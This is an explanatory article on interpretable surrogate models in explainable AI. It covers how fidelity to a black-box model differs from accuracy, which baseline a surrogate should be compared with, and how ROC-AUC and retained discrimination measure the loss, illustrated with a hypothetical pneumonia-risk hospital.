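# Interpretable surrogates and the black-box models they explain: the trade of accuracy for transparency

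## Black boxes, surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

An interpretable surrogate is a simple, readable predictive model that people build to imitate a complicated one they cannot read. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to the people who rely on them. Researchers were already extracting readable rules from neural networks in the early 1990s. Actuaries, medical researchers and regulators have since taken an interest, because the models that predict best are often ones that nobody can read. A surrogate usually predicts a little worse than the model it imitates. The size of that loss is a separate question from whether agreeing with a model is enough to explain it, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

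Suppose a hospital wants to estimate which newly admitted pneumonia patients are likely to die. It has several years of records showing each patient's age, breathing rate, blood pressure, test results, other illnesses and whether they survived. Its analysts train a neural network on those records. For a new patient, the network returns a probability of death, such as 0.23, without giving reasons.

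### Black boxes and readable models

The hospital's network is a black box, a trained model whose workings people cannot follow directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for people to understand and to functions whose owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is secret and also takes more than 130 inputs. The hospital's network is a black box only because it is complicated. The hospital's analysts can print every weight in it, but a doctor would learn nothing from the printout.

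Four kinds of model usually count as readable:

- A short decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Is the patient over 70? Is the breathing rate above 30?
- A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the reader takes from the top, stopping at the first one that fits the patient.
- A small linear model multiplies each of a few inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- An additive model is also a sum of separate effects, one for each input, but each effect can be a curve. The risk from age might stay flat until 65 and then climb. Some versions add effects for a few chosen pairs of inputs.

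*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that none of these families is inherently readable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin make the same point about linear and additive models in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). When hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, a user can inspect any single weight and still not understand the prediction.

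Whether a model is readable also depends on what the reader wants to do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, separates simulatability (a person can look over the whole model and work out its output by hand) from decomposability (a person can study each part on its own). An additive model with forty curves is decomposable but not simulatable. In practice, "readable" means that somebody has limited the model's size, and much of a surrogate's loss of accuracy comes from that limit.

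The hospital could also fit a native interpretable model, such as a short tree or an additive model, directly to the recorded deaths and survivals, without the network. This model may have exactly the same form as a surrogate. Whether it is the fairer comparison for a surrogate is a separate dispute.

### How to build a global surrogate

A global surrogate imitates the black box over its whole range of inputs. *Surrogate Models*, an article from the Society of Actuaries, describes how to build one in three steps, the first of which is to train the black box itself. The hospital's analysts would then proceed as follows.

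1. They choose a set of inputs. Past patient records will do, and the records need not include what happened to the patients.
2. They query the black box, running each record through the network and storing the probability that comes out.
3. They fit a small tree, or another readable model, with the stored probabilities as its target.
4. They test the result on patients whose records they did not use for the fitting.

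Fitting a global surrogate differs only slightly from ordinary model fitting. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about a model's decisions, trains a decision tree on the black box's predicted labels instead of the original ones. Testing the surrogate on new data matters because a tree can match the black box closely on the data used to fit it but poorly on other data. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the match on both training and test data in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*.

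Step 3 hides a compromise, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) sets out as a minimisation. Write f for the black box, g for the surrogate and G for the family of readable models under consideration. The analysts look for

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \text{mismatch}(f, g) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g)$$

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much mismatch they will accept for a simpler model. With λ near zero they get a close copy that may be too big to read.

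A surrogate can match some black boxes perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports Vidal and Schiffer's result that any random forest or boosted model, which combines the outputs of many trees, has a single decision tree that matches it on every possible input. That tree may not be readable. The survey also distinguishes complete fidelity, over the entire space of inputs, from empirical fidelity, over a finite set of points. Hospital analysts who test a surrogate on a few thousand patients measure its empirical fidelity, and they learn little about how well it matches the black box for patients unlike those.

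Training one model on another model's predictions instead of on the true outcomes is called distillation. Herbinger and colleagues treat the term as a synonym for building a global surrogate, but it is also used more broadly. Engineers distil large networks into smaller ones that need less computation but are just as opaque.

### TREPAN

The classic example dates from the mid-1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. An ordinary tree-growing program picks each split using only the training records that reach that branch, so its choices get worse deeper in the tree, where fewer records remain. TREPAN generates additional cases. If a branch covers patients over 70 with fast breathing, the algorithm invents more such patients and has the network classify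 them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, before every split. The algorithm draws each feature of an invented case from that feature's own distribution in the training data, which is convenient but can produce combinations that do not occur in real patients.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next by asking how much agreement there is to gain. For each branch it computes

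$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A branch that 30% of cases reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06. It goes ahead of a branch that 5% of cases reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. Growth stops on a branch once the network almost certainly gives all its cases the same class, and it stops altogether at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree four questions deep. A node can be more elaborate than a single question, though. TREPAN allows conditions of the form "at least two of these three".

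Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four data sets. One held the records of 303 heart-disease patients, with 13 inputs each. The networks classified 84.5% of test patients correctly and the TREPAN trees 81.8%. Trees from C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the recorded diagnoses, were right for 71.0%, although they were larger, averaging 17.5 internal nodes against TREPAN's 11.8. The ranking was the same on the other three data sets, but the margins were smaller. On a DNA task with 20,000 examples, TREPAN's lead over C4.5 was 1.1 percentage points. This may be because invented cases help most where real ones are scarce. C4.5 is also an old program, so the large gap on the heart data is weak evidence about what an interpretable model trained directly on the data could achieve today.

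### Local surrogates and related tools

A local surrogate imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single case, which may be enough for a doctor assessing one patient. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME makes many altered versions of the case by removing some of its features, obtains the black box's output for each, and weights each version by its closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with her own knowledge.

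The smaller scope makes a close match easier, because a curved boundary looks nearly straight up close. But a list that holds for one patient may fail for the next, and the result depends on what counts as near. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that small changes in the scale of the neighbourhood can produce very different explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore scores local surrogates on stability as well as fidelity, checking whether repeated runs on the same case give similar weights. Herbinger and colleagues study regional surrogates, which use a tree to divide the patients into groups and fit a separate linear model within each group.

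Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP values, which often appear alongside surrogates. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the expected prediction when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. SHAP values are attributions, meaning amounts that single inputs contributed to one prediction. A patient's SHAP values and the model's average prediction add up to the model's output for that patient.

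Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, described partial dependence curves, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To plot the curve for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 41, and so on. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, cautioned that the curves can mislead when inputs interact strongly, for example if a drug raised the risk for half the patients and lowered it for the rest.

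### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy, in the broad sense, is how well a model predicts the true outcome. Craven and Shavlik scored it as the percentage of test cases that a model classified correctly. Many other studies use ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs. For yes-or-no classifications it can be the percentage of cases on which the two agree. For probabilities, Herbinger and colleagues use R²:

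$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

Here f(xᵢ) and g(xᵢ) are the black box's and the surrogate's outputs for patient i, and f̄ is the black box's average output. A surrogate that copies the black box perfectly scores 1, and one that returns f̄ for every patient scores 0. The formula doesn't include the true outcomes, so fidelity can be computed without knowing which patients lived or died.

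A surrogate's measured fidelity can depend on whether we compare classifications or probabilities. If the hospital calls any patient above 0.5 high-risk, a black box that predicts 0.51 and a surrogate that predicts 0.99 give the same label, even though their probabilities differ by 0.48.

When two models each give one of two answers, every patient falls into one of four cases: both models are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease figures let us calculate how common each case was, if we treat the diagnosis as simply present or absent. The tree and the network agreed on 94.1% of patients, so they disagreed on 5.9%, and exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate overall, so it alone was right on 4.3% of patients and the tree alone on 1.6%. The shares that both got right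 and both got wrong follow by subtraction. The table lists all four shares beside invented patients from the pneumonia example.

| Case | What happened | Black box | Surrogate | Adds to surrogate's accuracy? | Adds to fidelity? | Share in the heart-disease data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Died | High risk | High risk | Yes | Yes | 80.2% |
| Only the black box right | Died | High risk | Low risk | No | No | 4.3% |
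| Only the surrogate right | Survived | High risk | Low risk | Yes | No | 1.6% |
| Both wrong | Died | Low risk | Low risk | No | Yes | 13.9% |

In the bottom row, the networks misclassified 15.5% of the heart patients, and the trees repeated about nine in ten of those mistakes. Each repeated mistake raised the fidelity score. On a set of DNA sequences called promoters, by contrast, the TREPAN trees were right more often (87.6% of the time) than they agreed with the networks they were copying (85.7%).

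High fidelity limits how much accuracy a surrogate can lose. If two models agree on 94.1% of cases, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 5.9 percentage points. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Two models that each classify 80% of patients correctly could disagree on as many as 40% of them, if they never misclassified the same patient.

Published work does not always distinguish fidelity from accuracy. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses both words for the match between surrogate and black box. Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" for the requirement that an explanation reproduce the model's output for the case at hand, which is fidelity, whether or not that output is true. A reader told that a surrogate has "95% accuracy" therefore has to check whether it was compared with the black box or with the true outcomes. There is also no single agreed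 way to score an explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with relevant metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. Fidelity is one of seven qualities that the metrics are meant to measure.

### Explaining a model or replacing it

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on what the surrogate is for. If the hospital keeps the network in service and uses the surrogate to find out what the network does, fidelity matters more. The surrogate must then reproduce the network's mistakes too, because doctors most need to find those. The ICO recommends surrogates for this kind of use, to diagnose models and expose bias.

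The hospital may instead switch the network off and let the surrogate make the predictions. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes black boxes in this role as stepping stones to the readable model that people want, and names accuracy as the key measure. *When stakes are high* (2020) builds a readable insurance pricing model to replace a black box in production, and reports accuracy and fidelity separately.

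The two aims conflict in a real case involving pneumonia. In records from the 1990s, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, probably because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively. A model trained on such records will rate asthma as protective, so using it to decide whom to send home would endanger those patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that an additive model later exposed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. A neural network from the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody noticed them at the time.

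A surrogate meant to explain that network should reproduce the asthma effect so that a doctor can see it. If the surrogate is meant to replace the network, the analysts should remove the effect, which they can do in an additive model by editing a single curve. The edit lowers the surrogate's fidelity to the network, and it would probably also lower accuracy on the old records, in which asthma patients did die less often.

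## Which model a surrogate should be compared with

A surrogate's loss of accuracy is the difference between its score and another model's, so it depends on which model is chosen for comparison. The hospital can compare its surrogate with the network the surrogate imitates, with a stronger classifier that the hospital never deployed, with a readable model fitted directly to the recorded deaths and survivals, or with guessing.

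### The case for the black box

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares ways of summarising large collections of decision trees, states that people can interpret a surrogate in place of a black box if the two are similar enough. This is the usual condition for relying on a surrogate, and it compares the surrogate only with the black box. If the black box misses a pattern in the data, a good surrogate will miss it too, and the omission should not count against the surrogate.

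Suppose the hospital's network (f) has a ROC-AUC of 0.91 and its surrogate (g) has 0.88. A research group has trained a much larger model (h) on the same records and reached 0.94. The surrogate trails the larger model by 0.06, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUC}(h) - \text{AUC}(g) = [\text{AUC}(h) - \text{AUC}(f)] + [\text{AUC}(f) - \text{AUC}(g)]$$

$$0.94 - 0.88 = [0.94 - 0.91] + [0.91 - 0.88] = 0.03 + 0.03$$

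The equation holds for any three models, because AUC(f) cancels. The difference between 0.94 and 0.91 is the loss in AUC from choosing f, which the hospital incurs whether or not anyone tries to explain the network. Only the difference between 0.91 and 0.88, the AUC gap, is due to the explanation.

A perfect surrogate would return exactly the network's output for every patient. Its AUC gap would be zero, but it would still trail the larger model by 0.03. Counting that difference against the surrogate would penalize even an exact copy of the network. Similarly, if the research group improved the larger model to 0.96, the actual surrogate's deficit against it would grow from 0.06 to 0.08, although neither the surrogate nor the network had changed. The AUC gap would stay at 0.03.

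Even the AUC gap depends partly on the type of surrogate, not only on how well the analysts did their work. If the network relies on combinations of inputs, a sum of one-input curves cannot match it, however carefully the analysts fit the curves.

### A question for each comparator

The other comparisons are still useful if they are kept distinct. The table adds an invented score of 0.89 for the native interpretable model (t).

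| Comparator | ROC-AUC | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box (f) | 0.91 | 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03 | What does transparency cost? |
| Stronger classifier (h) | 0.94 | 0.94 − 0.91 = 0.03 | Was f worth deploying? |
| Native interpretable model (t) | 0.89 | 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 | Was the detour through a black box needed? |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 | Does the surrogate say anything about who will die? |

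In this example, a readable model fitted directly to the outcomes beats the surrogate by 0.01, so going through the black box did not help. The surrogate's fidelity would not have shown this. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives another example, using data on medical insurance charges. A neural network scored an R² of 0.87 against the true charges, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, also measured by R², but scored only 0.67 against the true charges. A reader who saw only the surrogate's fidelity and the network's accuracy could not have known that a linear model fitted without the network would predict the charges better.

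The size of that loss is odd, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same records, they differ only by the linear part of the network's own errors. Eshbaugh's figures would then imply that this linear part accounts for 0.11 of the network's 0.13 of unexplained variance, and that a simple linear correction would have raised the network's explained variance to about 0.98. That seems too easy, which suggests that one of the models fitted poorly. The example shows that fitting a surrogate to a black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes can reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the usual size of the reduction. Fitting to the black box improved accuracy on Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, where TREPAN's trees beat C4.5's by about 11 percentage points.

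### Weak black boxes

Comparing a surrogate only with its own black box can make a poor surrogate look good if the black box is also poor. Suppose the hospital had trained its network carelessly and reached an AUC of only 0.78, with a surrogate at 0.77. The AUC gap would be 0.01, a third of the gap in the original example, but the surrogate would be much worse at ranking patients than the original one. If the black box were no better than chance, a surrogate that gave every patient the same probability would have an AUC gap of zero.

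In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) converted five models that predict death within a year of heart transplantation into nomograms, charts on which a doctor adds up points for each factor. A chart passed if it kept more than 90% of its source model's above-chance ROC-AUC, with a margin for statistical error. All five passed when tested on 9,255 patients from later years than the training data.

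Two of the five source models were simple ones, a published risk score called IMPACT and a logistic regression. Their charts passed too, but they scored 0.015 to 0.022 below two additive models that the team fitted directly to the outcomes. Those two models scored 0.645 and 0.647, so they were less than 0.15 above chance, and a shortfall of 0.015 to 0.022 is a tenth or more of that. If the 90% test had used the directly fitted models as its baseline, the same two charts would have kept only about 85% to 90%, and would probably have failed. Pigot and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion tests fidelity to the source model "rather than absolute clinical adequacy". (In stricter terms it compares two accuracies, since it never checks whether chart and source give the same patient the same risk.)

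This is a good reason to report how well the black box performs, but it doesn't require a different baseline for the explanation. For the carelessly trained network, the surrogate's total shortfall against the research group's model would be 0.94 − 0.77 = 0.16 + 0.01. The first part is the network's own shortfall and the second is the surrogate's further loss, so reporting both shows that the surrogate is a close copy of a poor model.

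### Black boxes trained to be easy to copy

A black box may also be easy to copy because it was trained to agree with its surrogate. In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) trained a neural network and a linear surrogate together. At each step, they adjust the surrogate to match the network's outputs more closely, then update the network to reduce both its error on the true outcomes and its disagreement with the surrogate. Ordinarily, analysts train the network only on the true outcomes and fit the surrogate afterwards.

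The table compares the two procedures on four data sets. F1 is a classification score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and higher is better. For mean squared error (MSE), lower is better. Mismatch is the average squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's outputs. The paper calls this Global Fidelity, although a lower value means a closer match.

| Data set and score | Network, ordinary training | Network, joint training | Linear model fitted directly | Mismatch, ordinary | Mismatch, joint |
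|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (MSE) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| Adult (F1) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| Housing (MSE) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| MAGIC (F1) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

Joint training clearly made the surrogates match their networks far more closely, although the exact ratios are unreliable because the smallest mismatches have reported uncertainties larger than the values themselves. The networks also predicted slightly worse on all four data sets. The drop was less than 3% in absolute terms, according to the paper's abstract. It looks larger relative to the networks' purpose, which was to predict better than a plain linear model. They lost between a sixth and a half of that advantage, with the largest share lost on MAGIC.

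In a control run, Charalampakos and colleagues again trained the two models side by side, but the network learned only from the true outcomes. On the housing data, the network's error returned to 0.23 and its mismatch with the surrogate to 0.31. So joint training had improved the match by producing a different network that was easier to copy, not by making the surrogate better at copying this one.

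The effect on the AUC gap is easy to work out with invented numbers. Say joint training takes the hospital's network from 0.91 to 0.89, and the new surrogate scores 0.885. The gap shrinks from 0.03 to 0.005, which looks like a sixfold improvement. But if we put the ordinarily trained network in the place of h, the full account is

$$0.91 - 0.885 = [0.91 - 0.89] + [0.89 - 0.885] = 0.02 + 0.005$$

Here the accuracy lost by choosing f counts as accuracy traded for transparency, because the hospital accepted a weaker network in order to explain it. If the network stays in use, the loss also affects patients directly. An ordinary surrogate is fitted after training and doesn't change the network's predictions. Studies of joint training should therefore report the score of the same network trained without the constraint. Charalampakos and colleagues do this, but they don't report how well their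 surrogates predict the true outcomes, so the equivalent of the AUC gap is missing.

Making a model easier to explain does not always make it less accurate. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) added a penalty that keeps the network nearly linear around each case but lets it curve over the whole range of inputs. During training, their method samples points near a case, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs there, and penalises the remaining error. Local surrogates such as LIME then matched the network at least 25% better, and often more than 50% better. Prediction error fell on three data sets and stayed about the same on the rest. In one housing example, LIME's explanation gave weight to all eleven inputs for the ordinary network but only seven for the penalised one. Such a penalty can also discourage a network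 from fitting noise, as ordinary regularisation does, which may be why accuracy did not suffer.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, had earlier trained networks so that small decision trees could imitate them. They penalised each network by the average number of questions a tree needs to reproduce its yes-or-no predictions. On tasks including sepsis and HIV treatment, the penalised networks predicted noticeably better than decision trees grown directly from the data. That comparison supports using the networks, but it does not show that the small trees imitating them would also beat trees grown from the data.

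### Surrogates that take over the job

The argument for using the black box as the baseline assumes that the black box stays in use. If a hospital replaces it with the surrogate, the hospital is choosing a model to use on patients, and the surrogate can fairly be compared with any other model the hospital could have used. For its insurance pricing model, *When stakes are high* reports the percentage by which the surrogate's prediction error exceeds the black box's. An insurer can see from this how much accuracy it would lose by switching to the surrogate, but it would also want to know whether a pricing model fitted directly to the claims would predict just as well.

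Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should normally fit an interpretable model directly instead of using a black box. Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models predict worse, calling it a myth, at least as a general rule. When the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, and analysts prepare the data carefully, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list.

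Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a secret score used by courts. That result alone is little evidence about the best black boxes, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a machine learning algorithm, and it may be another weak baseline. But Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods also predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants were asked to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

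Rudin argues that accurate, readable models should exist in many fields because limited data rarely single out one best model. Many different models come within a small margin of the top score, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical data sets. It provides no method for finding a readable model, and finding one can be a hard computational problem and may require an expert in the field.

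Readable models can also help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read its models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and tried again. A benchmark that gives every method the same finished data set cannot measure this advantage.

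Other evidence is less one-sided. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the best readable model trailed random forests by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in ROC-AUC on average. The review calls this gap modest, but a ROC-AUC difference near 0.1 would be a fifth of the distance from chance (0.5) to a perfect score (1.0).

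In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reply directly to Rudin. They rebuilt black boxes' predictions from SHAP values by averaging each input's contributions into a curve and adding up the curves. The mean ROC-AUC across their data sets was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for additive models fitted directly to the outcomes, and 0.895 for the rebuilt predictors. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations does well, and they treat the gap of 0.022 between the black box and the rebuilt predictor as the disadvantage of that combination compared with an interpretable model.

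That reading makes the wrong comparison. A hospital that keeps the black box and adds explanations still gets predictions at 0.917. The 0.022 measures how much of the black box's performance the explanations fail to account for. The relevant figure for Rudin's advice is the 0.017 the hospital would lose by using the directly fitted model instead. Whether that loss is too large depends on what the hospital gains by being able to check every prediction, and Selbæk and Hammer agree that this cannot be decided from a score.

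Starting from a black box can still make sense. In the transplant study, the directly fitted additive models did as well as the best source models, but Pigot and colleagues say such models "answer a different question", because they do not translate an existing model. The difference matters if a hospital has spent years validating its model, or if the model is a published score that nobody can retrain. A hospital starting from scratch has neither reason, and should at least try fitting an interpretable model directly first.

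Rudin proposes two rules that would push organisations to do so. The stricter rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models too, so t's score would be reported beside f's. This would be useful even to people who doubt that the trade-off is a myth, because it would show how large the trade-off is in each case.

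### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s usually wanted their rules to be both faithful and accurate. The leading framework, published by Andrews and colleagues in 1995, scored rules on fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify cases the same way). Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Depending on its settings, an algorithm Zhou had published with colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The 1995 framework offered no way to choose between these two sets of rules.

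Zhou's argument follows from the definitions of fidelity and accuracy alone. When the network misclassifies a patient in the test data, a surrogate cannot match both the network's prediction and the true label, so it must lose either fidelity or accuracy on that patient.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict only where the black box is wrong. In the heart-disease data, the trees repeated the networks' mistakes on 13.9% of patients. Correcting those predictions would have raised the trees' accuracy from 81.8% to 95.7% but lowered their fidelity from 94.1% to 80.2%. Copying the networks perfectly would also have raised the trees' accuracy, to the networks' 84.5%. A surrogate that is less accurate than its black box can therefore improve on both scores at once. If it is more accurate, it must disagree with the black box on some cases, and making it fully faithful would lower its accuracy to the black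 box's level.

Zhou concluded that people had confused replacing a neural network with explaining it. Zhou would not evaluate fidelity when the rules are meant to replace the network, which he calls "rule extraction *using* neural networks", or accuracy when they are meant to explain it, which he calls "rule extraction *for* neural networks". He even considers it undesirable for explanatory rules to predict better than the network, because they then fail to show how the network works.

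Tom Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) restates this argument for present-day explainable AI and holds that there is no coherent halfway point between the two projects. Bewley is mainly concerned with agents, programs that take a series of actions in a changing environment. An agent usually has no list of correct actions, so researchers judge it by its overall performance, such as how rarely it crashes a simulated car. A copy that differs slightly from the original can drift into situations the original never meets, and its errors then build up. In one experiment, Bewley and colleagues grew decision trees to copy driving programs. The largest trees matched the originals on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The largest trees were therefore the better choice for studying the original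 programs, but not for driving safely.

The AUC gap seems useful even for judging a surrogate built to explain, although Zhou's strict view would exclude it because it compares two accuracies. Eshbaugh's surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but lost much of the accuracy that made the network worth using, and fidelity alone would have hidden this. The gap can also mislead when used alone, because two models can have the same ROC-AUC and still disagree about many patients. One of the transplant charts shows why both measures are needed. Pigot and colleagues took the shape of each effect from the source model but used the recorded deaths to choose which effects to keep and how much weight to give them. The chart derived from IMPACT had a ROC-AUC 0.011 higher than IMPACT's own. That is an improvement for a hospital looking for a replacement, but it also means the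 chart scores some patients differently, which matters to a doctor who wants to know how IMPACT scores them.

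## How ROC-AUC measures the loss

ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients who died relative to those who survived, so it is a useful measure of accuracy but a poor measure of a surrogate's fidelity to the black-box model.

### From a curve to a count of pairs

To act on risk scores, a hospital picks a threshold and flags every patient who scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of patients who die that the hospital flags, and the false positive rate is the share of survivors that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

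Take six patients. P1, P2 and P3 died, and N1, N2 and N3 survived. From highest risk to lowest, the black box f ranks them

$$P_1 \quad P_2 \quad N_1 \quad P_3 \quad N_2 \quad N_3$$

The curve starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that the hospital flags nobody. As the threshold falls past one patient after another, the curve moves up by 1/3 for each patient who died and right by 1/3 for each survivor. For f it goes up, up, right, up, right, right. The area beneath it consists of three columns, one for each survivor, and each column is as high as the share of dying patients ranked above that survivor. The heights are 2/3 for N1 and 1 for both N2 and N3:

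$$\text{AUC}(f) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

By the same reasoning, the area for any number of patients is the share of dying patients ranked above a survivor, averaged over all survivors. This equals the share of death-survivor pairs that the model orders correctly. Here, f orders eight of the nine pairs correctly and wrongly places N1 above P3.

If a model gives both members of a pair the same score, the curve moves diagonally and the pair earns half credit. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) writes the full definition as

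$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{positive scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

Ties matter for surrogates because a short tree sorts patients into a few groups and gives everyone in a group the same probability. The number of correctly ordered pairs is the Mann-Whitney U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that U divided by the total number of pairs is the AUC.

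### The same AUC for different patients

Now suppose the surrogate g ranks the six patients

$$P_3 \quad P_1 \quad N_3 \quad P_2 \quad N_1 \quad N_2$$

It also gets one pair wrong, by placing N3 above P2, so its AUC is 8/9 and the AUC gap is zero. The two ROC curves are identical, since g's also goes up, up, right, up, right, right. Any other score computed from the ROC curve would therefore also be the same for both models.

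The hospital has three intensive care beds and gives them to the three patients with the highest scores.

| Patient | Outcome | f flags? | g flags? | Do f and g agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Died | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P2 | Died | Yes | No | No |
| P3 | Died | No | Yes | No |
| N1 | Survived | Yes | No | No |
| N2 | Survived | No | No | Yes |
| N3 | Survived | No | Yes | No |

Each model is right about four patients out of six, but they agree on only two. Their mistakes fall on four different people.

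ROC-AUC can show the disagreement if we count the three patients whom f flagged (P1, P2 and N1) as positive cases, instead of the patients who died. There are again nine pairs of one flagged and one unflagged patient. The surrogate ranks four of them correctly, putting P1 above N3 and N2, P2 above N2, and N1 above N2. Its AUC is therefore 4/9, slightly worse than chance, whereas f would score 9/9 against its own decisions.

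A surrogate's AUC measures accuracy if the labels are the true outcomes and a form of fidelity if they are the black box's decisions, so anyone reporting an AUC has to say which labels were used. The fidelity AUC is incomplete because it depends on the threshold chosen for f, and because a surrogate can score a perfect 1 while ranking the patients f flagged in a different order than f does.

Six patients form fifteen pairs. The AUC against the true outcomes uses only the nine pairs in which one patient died and the other survived, and f and g order seven of those the same way. In the other six pairs, both patients died or both survived, and f and g order only two the same way. A surrogate could order these six pairs differently without changing its AUC, as long as the nine mixed pairs kept their order.

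### Retained discrimination

A gap of 0.03 is small for a black box with an AUC of 0.91. For one with an AUC of 0.56, it would be half of everything the model had achieved beyond guessing. Retained discrimination takes this into account by measuring both models from chance:

$$\text{retained discrimination} = \frac{\text{AUC}(g) - 0.5}{\text{AUC}(f) - 0.5}$$

For the hospital's network and surrogate, this is 0.38 / 0.41, or about 93%. Subtracting 0.5 is necessary because a surrogate that gave every patient the same probability would have an AUC of 0.5, which is 55% of the network's 0.91, even though it would have kept none of the network's ability to rank patients. Bankers already use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when a model ranks no better than chance. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) defines it as 2 × AUC − 1. Retained discrimination is the surrogate's Gini coefficient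 divided by the black box's.

Suppose the hospital requires its surrogate to keep at least 90%. Provided that f does better than chance, multiplying both sides by its above-chance AUC gives

$$\text{AUC}(g) - 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.90\,\big(\text{AUC}(f) - 0.5\big)$$

and collecting the constants (0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05) turns this into

$$T = \text{AUC}(g) - 0.90\,\text{AUC}(f) - 0.05 \;\geq\; 0$$

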